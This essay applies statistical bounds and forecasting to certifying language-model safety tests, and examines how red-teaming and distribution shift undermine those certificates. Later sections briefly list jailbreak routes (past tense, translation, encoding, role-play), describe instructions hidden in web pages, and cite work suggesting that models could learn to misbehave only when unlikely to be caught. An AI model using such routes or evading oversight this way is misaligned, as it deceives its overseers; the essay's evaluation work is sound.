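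Part of that is the weakness of Hoeffding-type bounds for rare failures. A version of the ghost-sample argument for clean tests does better. If a filter's true failure rate is high, the two samples together should contain many failures, and it would take a long run of luck in the coin tosses for all of them to land in the ghost sample. This gives

$$p(h)\le\frac{2}{n}\left(\log_2\Pi_H(2n)+\log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right),$$

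which is 7.5% for the nine-feature filter. Bringing it down to 1% would take about 29,000 clean test prompts, compared with 299 for a filter fixed in advance. The bound has to hold for the least favourable distribution and for the unluckiest choice of filter, so the true rate is probably much lower, but the developer cannot certify that from the same data. Tuning on 1,500 prompts and testing on the other 1,500 would give 0.2%.

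### Why VC bounds say nothing about large networks

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, settled the VC dimension of a common type of neural network almost completely. Each unit in such a network applies a function made of straight pieces, such as the popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If $d(W,L)$ is the largest VC dimension of any such network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers, then for some constants $c$ and $C$,

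$$c\,WL\log(W/L)\le d(W,L)\le C\,WL\log W.$$

The VC dimension can thus be larger than the number of weights, and it grows with depth. The lower bound comes from constructing a network that stores the labels as binary digits of its weights and uses its later layers to read out the right digit. This lets one weight hold many labels, much as one frequency does for the sine waves.

A network with 7 billion weights and 32 layers has $WL=224$ billion. Language models also contain operations that the theorem does not cover, but the exact VC dimension $d$ hardly matters, because with 3,000 test prompts the uniform bound falls below 100% only if $d$ is less than about 520. Even if $d$ were no larger than the number of weights, 7 billion, the developer would need nearly 40 billion test prompts to get the bound below 100%. If a class can produce every pattern on the test set, it can produce a clean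 record by memorising the right responses, and a clean record is then no evidence about other inputs.

If a developer uses the test data only to choose among 20 system prompts, the class has 20 members, and none of this affects the developer. The VC dimension of the full network matters only if the test data influenced all the weights, for example because the developer trained on the test prompts.

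### Paying by the bit

Between a short list and the set of all possible networks, the developer can use a more flexible form of the union bound. The candidates do not need equal allowances. Before the test, the developer can divide $\delta$ unevenly, with a share $P(h)$ for each version $h$ and larger shares for the versions that seem likelier to win. As long as the shares add up to no more than 1, the certificate after a clean test is

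$$u\approx\frac{\ln\big(1/P(h)\big)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Binary codes provide such shares. If every possible version has a code, and no code is the beginning of another, then $P(h)=2^{-B}$ is a valid share for a version whose code is $B$ bits long. Seldin calls the result the Occam's razor bound because it favours versions with short codes. With 3,000 test prompts, each extra bit adds about 0.023 percentage points to the bound at first.

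The table shows how much several choices weaken the certificate if the released version passes all 3,000 prompts. The rows for the 50-token system prompts assume that the developer fixed the length beforehand.

| What the developer chose with the test data | Bits | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.10% |
| One of 20 listed system prompts | 4.3 | 0.20% |
| One of a million listed settings | 20 | 0.56% |
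| A small change to the weights | 80 | 1.9% |
| A 50-token system prompt, at 3 bits a token | 150 | 3.5% |
| Any 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 830 | 17.5% |
| A standard fine-tuning update | 800,000 | 100% |

The two 50-token rows could describe the same system prompt. Treating all token strings as equally likely gives most of the total share to gibberish. If the developer instead takes the shares from a language model chosen before the test, prompts in ordinary English get much larger shares and therefore tighter certificates.

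PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a version picked at random. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over versions, fixed before the test, and $Q$ another that the developer chooses afterwards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat p(Q)\,\|\,p(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\hat p(Q)$ and $p(Q)$ are the observed and true failure rates averaged over $Q$. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far the developer moved from $P$ to $Q$, and the lowercase kl is the same measure for two coins that land heads with probabilities $\hat p(Q)$ and $p(Q)$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one version $h$, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is $\ln(1/P(h))$, as in the Occam bound. If many settings of the model's weights work about equally well, spreading $Q$ over them gives a smaller $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ than choosing exactly one.

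### Description-length certificates for judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied these ideas to models that label answers as safe or unsafe. They took five existing safety judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on four datasets. Only the fine-tuning update adds to the description, because the original judge was fixed before anyone looked at the data.

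The remaining problem was to make the update short. LoRA, the usual parameter-efficient method of fine-tuning, produced updates of 0.8 million to 28 million bits on the largest dataset. Its bound was 100% in every case, even with 300,567 examples. The researchers' own variant, LoRA-GT, trains as few as one number per layer and rounds each to a few bits. For an 8-billion-parameter judge with 32 layers, that takes 64 bits for the numbers and 16 for a shared scale. Choosing the best of $K$ such set-ups afterwards adds $\log_2K$ bits, rounded up.

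With 792 examples from Egida, a collection of jailbreak attempts, the five judges had certified error rates of 36% to 40%, but measured error rates of 14% to 20% on separate test data. On the largest dataset, BeaverTails, the certified rates were 17% to 23% and the measured ones 16% to 21%. The compressed judges made more mistakes than the ordinary LoRA versions, by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points on BeaverTails, but they could be certified with the same data used to train them.

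Lamb and colleagues also compared the description-length bound with one computed from held-out examples. The held-out bound became tighter once they reserved about 10% of the two smaller datasets, or 1% of a dataset with 28,984 examples. On BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other. The description-length approach is therefore most useful when labelled data are too scarce to set any aside. It would not help the chat assistant's developer much with the judge, because the developer can't tell from a limit on overall mistakes what fraction of real failures the judge catches. If only 5% of answers are harmful, a judge that passes every answer has an error rate of 5% but catches none of the harmful ones.

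The paper states that the examples may include jailbreaks and long conversations, but the model that writes the answers, its settings, its system prompt and the distribution of user prompts must stay the same between certification and deployment. If a change to any of these alters the distribution of examples, the certificate must be recomputed on a labelled sample from the new distribution.

### Certificates for compressed models

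Descriptions can also be longer than necessary, because two models with different stored weights may behave identically. This happens often with quantized models, which store or compute numbers at low precision to save memory, because rounding removes small differences. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) therefore add together the shares of all implementations with the same behaviour. In their simplest example, three implementations have equal shares and two of them behave alike. The description length is $\ln 3$ for a single implementation but only $\ln(3/2)$ for the shared behaviour, a reduction of $\ln 2$, or exactly one bit.

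In tests on six small four-layer language models, this saved about 1,400 to 3,200 bits. For one model, the bound on prediction loss, computed from 530,000 text samples, fell from 0.633 to 0.602 bits per predicted token. The gain over ordinary compression was modest but appeared in all six models, and the bound remains valid when the developer uses the same samples to select the model.

A second set of results shows that a certificate can cover a very large family of models without being weakened by the family's size. For OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, Eamaz and Soltanalian chose 27,550 weights in the output layer whose signs could be flipped in any combination, which makes $2^{27{,}550}$ possible models. They then drew 8,192 fresh text samples and counted a sample as a failure if the calculation could not rule out that some combination changed a prediction. Each sample therefore counted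 once for the whole family, just as each template counted once for all its variants in the previous section. With one setting of the model's working memory, there were four failures and the certified limit was 0.217%. With a more compressed setting, there were six failures and the limit was 0.260%.

These limits apply when the samples come from a population of texts that the researchers specified in advance and only the model's output layer changes. They certify that a modified model agrees with the original, so a harmful answer that stays harmful counts as a success.

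### Reusing one test set

Developers seldom write all their candidates before the test. They run one version, look at what went wrong, change something and run the same prompts again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing test data this way can greatly overstate accuracy. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin toss, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and at least a certain size in both sets, then built a classifier that took a vote of the 500 most strongly correlated. No classifier can be expected to be right more than half the time on new data of this kind, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set.

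An attribute that passed the check against the holdout set was, by chance, shifted toward the correct label on the holdout examples by about 0.015 standard deviations on average. That shift is negligible for one attribute, but over 500 attributes the shifts add up to 7.6, against a typical spread of 22 in the total vote, which is enough to raise holdout accuracy from 50% to 63%. A union bound over a list of candidates could not have helped, because the final classifier was not on any list before the analyst saw the holdout results.

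Dwork and colleagues note that if the developer stays within a class that a uniform bound covers, the order of the choices makes no difference. Otherwise, if the earlier results fed back to the developer can take at most $N$ different values, the chance of a false certificate grows at most $N$-fold.

As a result, some kinds of feedback weaken the certificate far less than others. Suppose the chat assistant's developer tries up to 20 versions on the same 3,000 prompts, learns only whether each one passed, and releases the first to pass. The developer reaches each version only if all the earlier ones failed, so only one history can lead to it. There are therefore 20 possible versions, and the certificate is 0.2%. If the developer also sees the number of failures each time, each run has 3,001 possible results, and the bound for the twentieth version rises to about 5%.

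Reading the failing prompts reveals even more, but the developer can exclude them and base the certificate on the rest. Suppose the first version fails on at most ten of 3,000 prompts, and the developer studies those failures and writes a second version that passes the remaining 2,990 or more. After allowing for every way of choosing ten or fewer prompts from the 3,000, the certificate is about 2.3%.

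Dwork and colleagues built two algorithms on the idea of limited feedback. SparseValidate answers yes/no questions about the holdout set until it has raised a fixed number of alarms. Most answers are therefore "no alarm", so the number of possible answer histories stays small. Thresholdout compares a candidate's average on the training set with its average on the holdout set. If they roughly agree, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the coin-toss experiment.

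Thresholdout's guarantee allows a huge number of questions, but it is little use for rare failures. With the theorem's constants, answering 20 questions to within one percentage point on a budget of one requires more than 100 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 in their experiment, with looser settings than the proof requires, and said the theoretical values were not meant for direct use. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative in which researchers explore one set of data freely and use a protected set only to confirm the resulting hypotheses. It handles a wider range of hypotheses than Thresholdout.

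The chat assistant's developer has a simpler remedy, because the stock of prompts is large. Drawing 3,000 new prompts after the last change restores the 0.1% certificate. If the model fails the new test and the developer tries again with another fresh set, the attempts must share the 5% allowance, and 20 planned attempts bring the bound back to 0.2%. Reusing one set with pass-or-fail feedback gives the same bound, but fresh prompts let the developer study every failure in detail between attempts.

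### Any distribution, provided it stays the same

Statisticians call the bounds in this section distribution-free because they hold with the same constants for any T. But they limit the failure rate only under T, as does the certificate for one fixed model.

In the ghost-sample proof, swapping a real case with a ghost case leaves the probabilities unchanged only if both come from the same distribution. If the ghost cases came from D and the real ones from T, a swap would put a customer's message among the red-team prompts, and the probabilities would change. VC dimension also helps estimate the distance between T and D from samples, but that requires inputs from D.

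More test prompts, a smaller class and a shorter description each bring the certificate closer to $p_T$. A filter with a single adjustable threshold could handle a million test prompts without a failure and still let through every harmful answer in a language that none of the developer's prompts used.

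## Rare failures when deployment is far larger than the test

Suppose T and D are still the same, so the certificate from the developer's 3,000 clean test prompts also covers deployment. The chat assistant then fails in at most 0.0998% of conversations, counting each prompt as one conversation. Over ten million conversations, a failure rate at that limit would produce about 10,000 failures, and the certificate would still be true. The developer might tolerate 10,000 rude replies, but not 10,000 sets of working instructions for a poison. By the rule of three, a developer who can accept only ten failures in ten million conversations needs about three million clean test prompts.

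### The chance of at least one failure

For the gravest harms, even one failure may be too many. An assistant with failure rate $p$ fails at least once in $N$ uses with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. If the certificate is true, that probability is at most

$$1-(1-u)^N=1-\delta^{N/n}.$$

For the next 3,000 conversations the limit is 95%, which is hardly any assurance. It stays below 5% only for the next 51.

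Turning this limit into an actual probability requires a prior. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the test, then after $n$ clean answers

$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure in }N)=1-\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n+N}dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n}dp}=\frac{N}{n+N+1}.$$

After 3,000 clean answers, that is 3.2% for the next 100 conversations, 50% for the next 3,000 and 99.97% for the next ten million.

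Few people hold this prior, which gives a 50% chance that a product ready for release fails more than half the time. The answer depends heavily on which prior replaces it. Someone who started with a 50% chance that the assistant never fails, and spread the other 50% evenly over failure rates from 0 to 1, would put the chance of a failure in ten million conversations at only 0.03%. But it is hard to justify believing that a model never fails when it chooses its words partly at random.

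When an AI agent can retry a task, the effect of scale also depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Evaluators start the agent ten times at each step, and it never succeeds. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, these results certify, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. With a small success probability $p$ at each step, the chance of finishing within $B$ attempts is about $Bp^4$ in the first case and $(Bp)^4/24$ in the second, so it grows much faster with $B$ when the agent keeps its progress. Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment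 than it was from the evaluators' prepared starting points, an assumption the test does not check.

### The earlier argument about aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem with flight-control software in the early 1990s. Civil aviation required fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this target reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they saw no way to show that software met it. With a flat prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing survives a further time $t$ with probability $t_0/(t_0+t)$, which is the continuous version of the result above. A system therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free operation to have an even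 chance of surviving another billion.

A more optimistic prior does not help much. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after a 1,000-hour test with no failures, that a system had a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the observer already put that chance at 46% before the test.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long such tests would take. If a system has a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single failure would take more than a million years to appear, on average, when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

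They also examined two shortcuts. The first was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the six programs they analysed. The second was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will rarely fail together. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

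Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either relax the requirement or stop trying to measure reliability by experiment, and they liked neither option. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on it being extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

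Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their message but denied setting a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the judge of correct output could be trusted. The chat assistant's developer is in a similar position. Running three million prompts is far more practical than testing an aircraft for a million years, but the certificate would still be only as reliable as the judge of the model's outputs.

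### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a prompt came to causing a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Many requests that had looked safe therefore had a small but measurable chance of producing a harmful answer.

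Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to forecast failures in a larger deployment. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, which for failures is the $q(x)$ defined earlier. They first measure it for each of $m$ evaluation queries and convert it to a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln q).$$

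The score rises with $q$ and spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero. Let $S(\psi)$ be the fraction of all queries that score above $\psi$. For a broad family of distributions, extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that $\ln S$ is close to a straight line at the highest scores. Jones and colleagues therefore fit

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

to the ten highest scores, estimating $S$ at the $i$-th highest as $i/(m+1)$. To forecast the worst of $n$ deployment queries, they find the score that one query in $n$ should exceed, $\psi_n=-(\ln n+b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability, $\exp(-e^{-\psi_n})$.

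On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln q$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst of the developer's 3,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of failure, the tenth worst has a one in a million chance, and those between them lie on the line. The assistant would almost certainly pass the test. But $-\ln q$ is 13.8 for the tenth worst prompt and 9.2 for the worst, so each tenfold increase shrinks it by a third. The forecast chance of failure is then 0.2% for the worst of 30,000 prompts, 1.7% for the worst of 300,000 and about 11% for the worst of ten million.

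Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they forecast how bad the worst query would be in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were much more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, where the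 average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

These forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but they are not certificates, because nothing limits how often they may be too low. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work and explicitly assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. To forecast the worst of ten million prompts from 3,000, the developer would have to extrapolate further than Jones and colleagues did in any of their tests of worst-query risk.

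### Later tests of the forecast

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of a single harmful sentence. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight each by how likely the original model was to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model directly, but requires access to the model's weights.

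They then estimated the risk of 7,725 paraphrased requests and used a random 30% of them to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The predictions matched closely, but this was an easy test of extrapolation because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split could put paraphrases of one request in both. The differences in risk between paraphrases are more worrying. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request for advice on spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance when the request was reworded with the same meaning.

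Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts that a dataset had labeled toxic. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the evaluation set.

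They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight far beyond the evaluation scores, which is false for several common distributions, including the bell curve. The second is that the evaluation set contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. The second assumption can fail even when T and D are the same. A type of prompt that makes up one in 100,000 queries will probably be absent from a test of 3,000 queries but will appear about 100 times in ten million. The ten highest test scores may carry no information about it.

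Schwarzer and Niekum also show that random variation usually raises the forecast, because the method tends to underestimate how rare the highest evaluation scores are. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues found more forecasts too high than too low. The upward bias is not a dependable safety margin, since a rare, dangerous type of prompt can easily outweigh it. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until its worst failures follow the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2.

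Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid extrapolation by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, they find the most severe tenth of responses, search similar prompts for the most severe tenth of those, and multiply the fractions. Three such steps reach a one in 1,000 event with a few hundred queries. The method needs a distribution that a computer can explore this way, so their prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers. They warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Replaying real traffic would be more realistic, but it loses precision when failures are rare enough.

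### Proven lower bounds

For some models, a developer can prove a lower bound on the probability of failure on a particular prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches this tree for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. The total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, no matter how many harmful answers the search misses.

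The judge must count an answer as harmful once any part of it is harmful, whatever comes later. The search can then stop at that part and count every answer that begins this way as harmful. To find these beginnings quickly, the search follows patterns in the model's internal activations that distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. If those patterns are misleading, the search finds less harm and the bound is lower but still correct.

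Nazeri and colleagues tested two models on four prompts, with a budget of 1,000 tokens for each setting. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers in the reported results, so its lower bounds were all zero. The tree search gave lower bounds from zero to 1.3 in a million. For three of the prompts, the judge was a list of three forbidden terms, so an answer that warned the user about the law and then named a common hacking tool counted as harmful.

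A lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer can prove that a model violates a standard, but not that it meets one. If a standard allows at most one harmful answer in ten million to a given prompt, a lower bound of 1.3 in a million proves a violation, with no need to allow for an unlucky sample. A low value, however, may mean either that harmful answers are very improbable or that the search missed them. In one setting, the lower bound for the model Phi-4 was zero, while the upper bound from sampling was 26%. To prove by the same method that the model meets the standard, the developer would have to find harmless answers whose probabilities add up to almost 1, and there are usually far too many possible wordings for that.

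The bound is also for a single prompt, so its effect on $p_D$ depends on how often customers send that prompt. If the prompt makes up one in 1,000 of the assistant's ten million conversations, a bound of 1.3 in a million guarantees an average of only 0.013 failures from it. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts, but the developer would then have to supply the distribution, and before release the developer has only T.

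## How red-teaming before release breaks the shared-distribution assumption

Every certificate so far has carried over to deployment because T and D were the same. Red-teaming before release makes them differ, partly on purpose, and the model may also behave differently on the same input. Write $q_T(x)$ for the chance of failure on input $x$ in the test and $q_D(x)$ for the chance in deployment. The gap between the two failure rates then splits exactly into two parts:

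$$p_D-p_T=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[q_T(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[q_T(x)]}_{\text{different inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[q_D(x)-q_T(x)]}_{\text{different behaviour on the same input}}$$

The chat assistant's certificate limits $p_T$ to 0.0998%, but it limits neither part of the gap.

### Four kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone. Each input keeps the same chance of failure, so $q_T=q_D$ and the second part of the gap is zero. Developers can easily mistake this shift for a fault in the model. Suppose complaints about the assistant double in the week after an advertising campaign aimed at teenagers. The new customers may use slang that the assistant has always misread, though it might seem that an update has damaged the model.

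In a simpler case, only the shares of request types change, and the inputs within each type stay the same. If type $k$ has share $w_k$ and failure rate $r_k$, the overall failure rate is $\sum_k w_kr_k$. An assistant that fails on 1% of tax questions and 0.01% of everything else has an overall rate of 0.03% when tax questions make up 2% of its traffic, and 0.21% when they make up 20%. Updating the shares corrects the estimate only if each $r_k$ stays the same. The failure rate on tax questions could rise if people who write the night before the tax deadline ask harder questions than people who write in autumn.

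Conditional shift is a change in the chance of failure on a given recorded input. For example, the assistant may correctly name the health minister during the test, then give the same answer after a cabinet reshuffle has made it wrong. A developer who compares prompts and answers from before and after release will see no difference.

Whether an attack counts as conditional shift or covariate shift can depend on what the developer records. Suppose customers ask the assistant to summarise web pages, and an attacker later hides instructions in one of them. If the developer logs only the request and the page's address, the same recorded input has become more dangerous, which is conditional shift. If the developer also logs the page's text, the recorded input has changed, which is covariate shift.

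Finally, the developer may change the system itself by quantizing the model, adjusting the temperature, rewriting the system prompt or connecting new tools. In the formula this is a conditional shift, but the developer causes it and could avoid it. It is easy to miss because the model keeps its name and training, and customers may keep sending the same messages.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured how much such a change can weaken a statistical guarantee. In conformal prediction, a model returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. The method uses questions with known answers to fix a probability cut-off, and the set includes every option that the model scores at or above it. The guarantee requires the model to score new questions in the same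 way as the questions used to fix the cut-off.

Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the questions and the trained models the same and varied only the quantization and the temperature, in twelve combinations. They tested eight small models on multiple-choice and classification tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, they fixed deployment at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. When they set the cut-off using that same configuration, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When they used one of the other eleven, the figure fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst. This is probably because a low temperature concentrates probability on the model's top-ranked option. If that option is wrong, the right answer's probability can drop below a cut-off set at a higher temperature.

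The effect was much smaller on some tasks. When sorting texts by topic, models had average coverage between 79.5% and 94.6% under mismatched settings, so some exceeded the guaranteed level. Doula and Mühlhäuser have no theory that predicts which changes will lower coverage, and their averages combine changes in temperature with changes in precision. Using the most cautious of the twelve cut-offs restored the guarantee in nearly every case but made the answer sets larger. A chat assistant's failure rate might change by a different amount, but a developer who tests at one temperature and serves customers at another has no certificate for the second.

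Some safety tests deliberately change the system being tested. In its September 2026 assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic said the models had run without the cyber safeguards that accompany its released models, as is standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Removing the safeguards makes sense when testing what a model can do, but the resulting failure rate applies to a system that customers do not use.

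### Testers choose prompts because they expect failure

Red-teamers favour inputs on which they expect the model to fail, whether or not customers would send them. Such a test overstates the failure rate, and so errs on the safe side, only if the testers choose inputs on which the model is in fact weak.

The following example uses invented numbers and involves two assistants and a red-team stock made up entirely of jailbreak attempts. Each assistant treats a given input the same way in the test and in use.

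| Type of prompt | Share of test | Share of deployment | Assistant A fails | Assistant B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 100% | 0.01% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Questions about attached documents | 0% | 10% | 0.0001% | 5% |
| Everything else | 0% | 89.99% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| **Failure rate in the test** | | | **5%** | **0.01%** |
| **Failure rate in deployment** | | | **0.0006%** | **0.5%** |

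Assistant A fails about 8,000 times as often in red-teaming as in deployment. Assistant B fails one-fiftieth as often in red-teaming as in deployment, and has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 red-team prompts without a failure. B looks far safer in the test, but its customers encounter failures about 800 times as often as A's do. The developer may still worry more about A, because a successful jailbreak can do much more harm than an invented figure in a summary, even though each counts as one failure.

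Kaur measured how far the wording of real benchmarks is from ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench (a set of 400 harmful requests) with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Kaur scored the similarity of prompts in two ways, by the words they contain and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 on one measure and 0.19 on the other. The average between benchmark prompts and real queries was about 0.06 on both, lower by a factor of 3.1 to 3.5.

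Kaur also calculated distances between whole collections. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). By this measure, switching from one benchmark to the other changes T about as much as switching to ordinary chat does.

These figures cover only part of deployment, because LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use. Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from ordinary queries but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Distance in wording is also only a rough guide to failure rates, since a model can handle two very different prompts equally well and fail on only one of two nearly identical prompts.

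### A campaign is one trial

When a tester adapts each prompt to the model's last answer, the raw success rate depends heavily on how the tester spends their time. A tester who finds a working phrase on the 20th prompt and uses the other 80 on variations of it might report 81 successes in 100, even if customers rarely use such phrases.

This is why Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. For a second trial, another operator has to start from nothing, or an automated attacker has to restart with a new random seed. If 100 clean probes were independent trials, they would give an upper bound of 3% at 95% confidence, but as one trial they give a bound of 95%. Thirty independent campaigns without a success would lower it to 9.5%. Counting campaigns bounds the chance that another campaign of the same kind succeeds, which matters for determined attackers but is not a failure rate for ordinary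 customers.

A single campaign can nevertheless provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Let $a_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and $a_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the model is unsafe shrink by a factor that Kaur expresses in bits, with one bit for each halving:

$$\text{evidence}=n\left|\log_2\frac{1-a_1}{1-a_0}\right|$$

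With success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, one failed campaign gives 3.17 bits of evidence, which cuts the odds to a ninth. When the candidate failure rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the developer's 3,000 clean prompts give 2.17 bits, and it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to match the campaign.

When attack campaigns succeed at a rate of 0.9 against unsafe models and 0.85 against safe ones, a failed campaign gives less than 0.6 bits of evidence that the model is safe, because attackers usually beat safe models too. Five such failures give 2.92 bits, still less than one failure gives when the rates are 0.9 and 0.1. A success gives even less evidence, raising the odds that the model is unsafe by only 6%, compared with a ninefold rise when the rates are 0.9 and 0.1. An attack success rate alone is not enough to distinguish these two situations.

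Kaur chose these rates for illustration. Measuring $a_1$ requires a reference model known to be capable of the harm. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never publish how often their campaigns succeed against them. Estimating $a_0$ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable, but a cautious calculation needs only an upper limit on $a_0$.

### Developers train on the failures and test again

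When red-teamers find failures, the developer trains the model to avoid them and repeats the test. If the developer draws fresh prompts after the last change, the test again gives a valid certificate for $p_T$. But training on those failures improves the model most on prompts like the ones in the stock, so a linking assumption that was reasonable before the training may now be false. For example, the model may no longer do about as well on customers' messages as on the stock.

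Suppose the chat assistant originally failed on 2% of prompts both in the stock and in deployment. The developer trains it on the failures until 3,000 fresh prompts from the stock produce no failures, then certifies a failure rate of at most 0.1%. If the training removed only half of the failures that customers would encounter, the deployment failure rate $p_D$ is still 1%. Training on the red-team prompts made the failure rate on the stock a poor estimate of $p_D$.

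Kaur distinguishes "behavioral safety", refusing particular wordings of a request, from "structural safety", avoiding the harm however the request is worded. Published attacks have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or wrapping it in role-play. Kaur recommends that developers also report how consistently the model handles rewordings of the same request, and how much more often new kinds of attack succeed than known ones. A large gap suggests that training taught the model to resist the known attacks specifically.

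The cycle continues after release. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written with the evaluation group Apollo Research, OpenAI notes that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new evaluations and then work to improve the scores. Uncaught misbehaviour doesn't enter the tests, so repeated rounds of this could favour models that misbehave only when they are unlikely to be caught.

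### Customers and attackers adapt after launch

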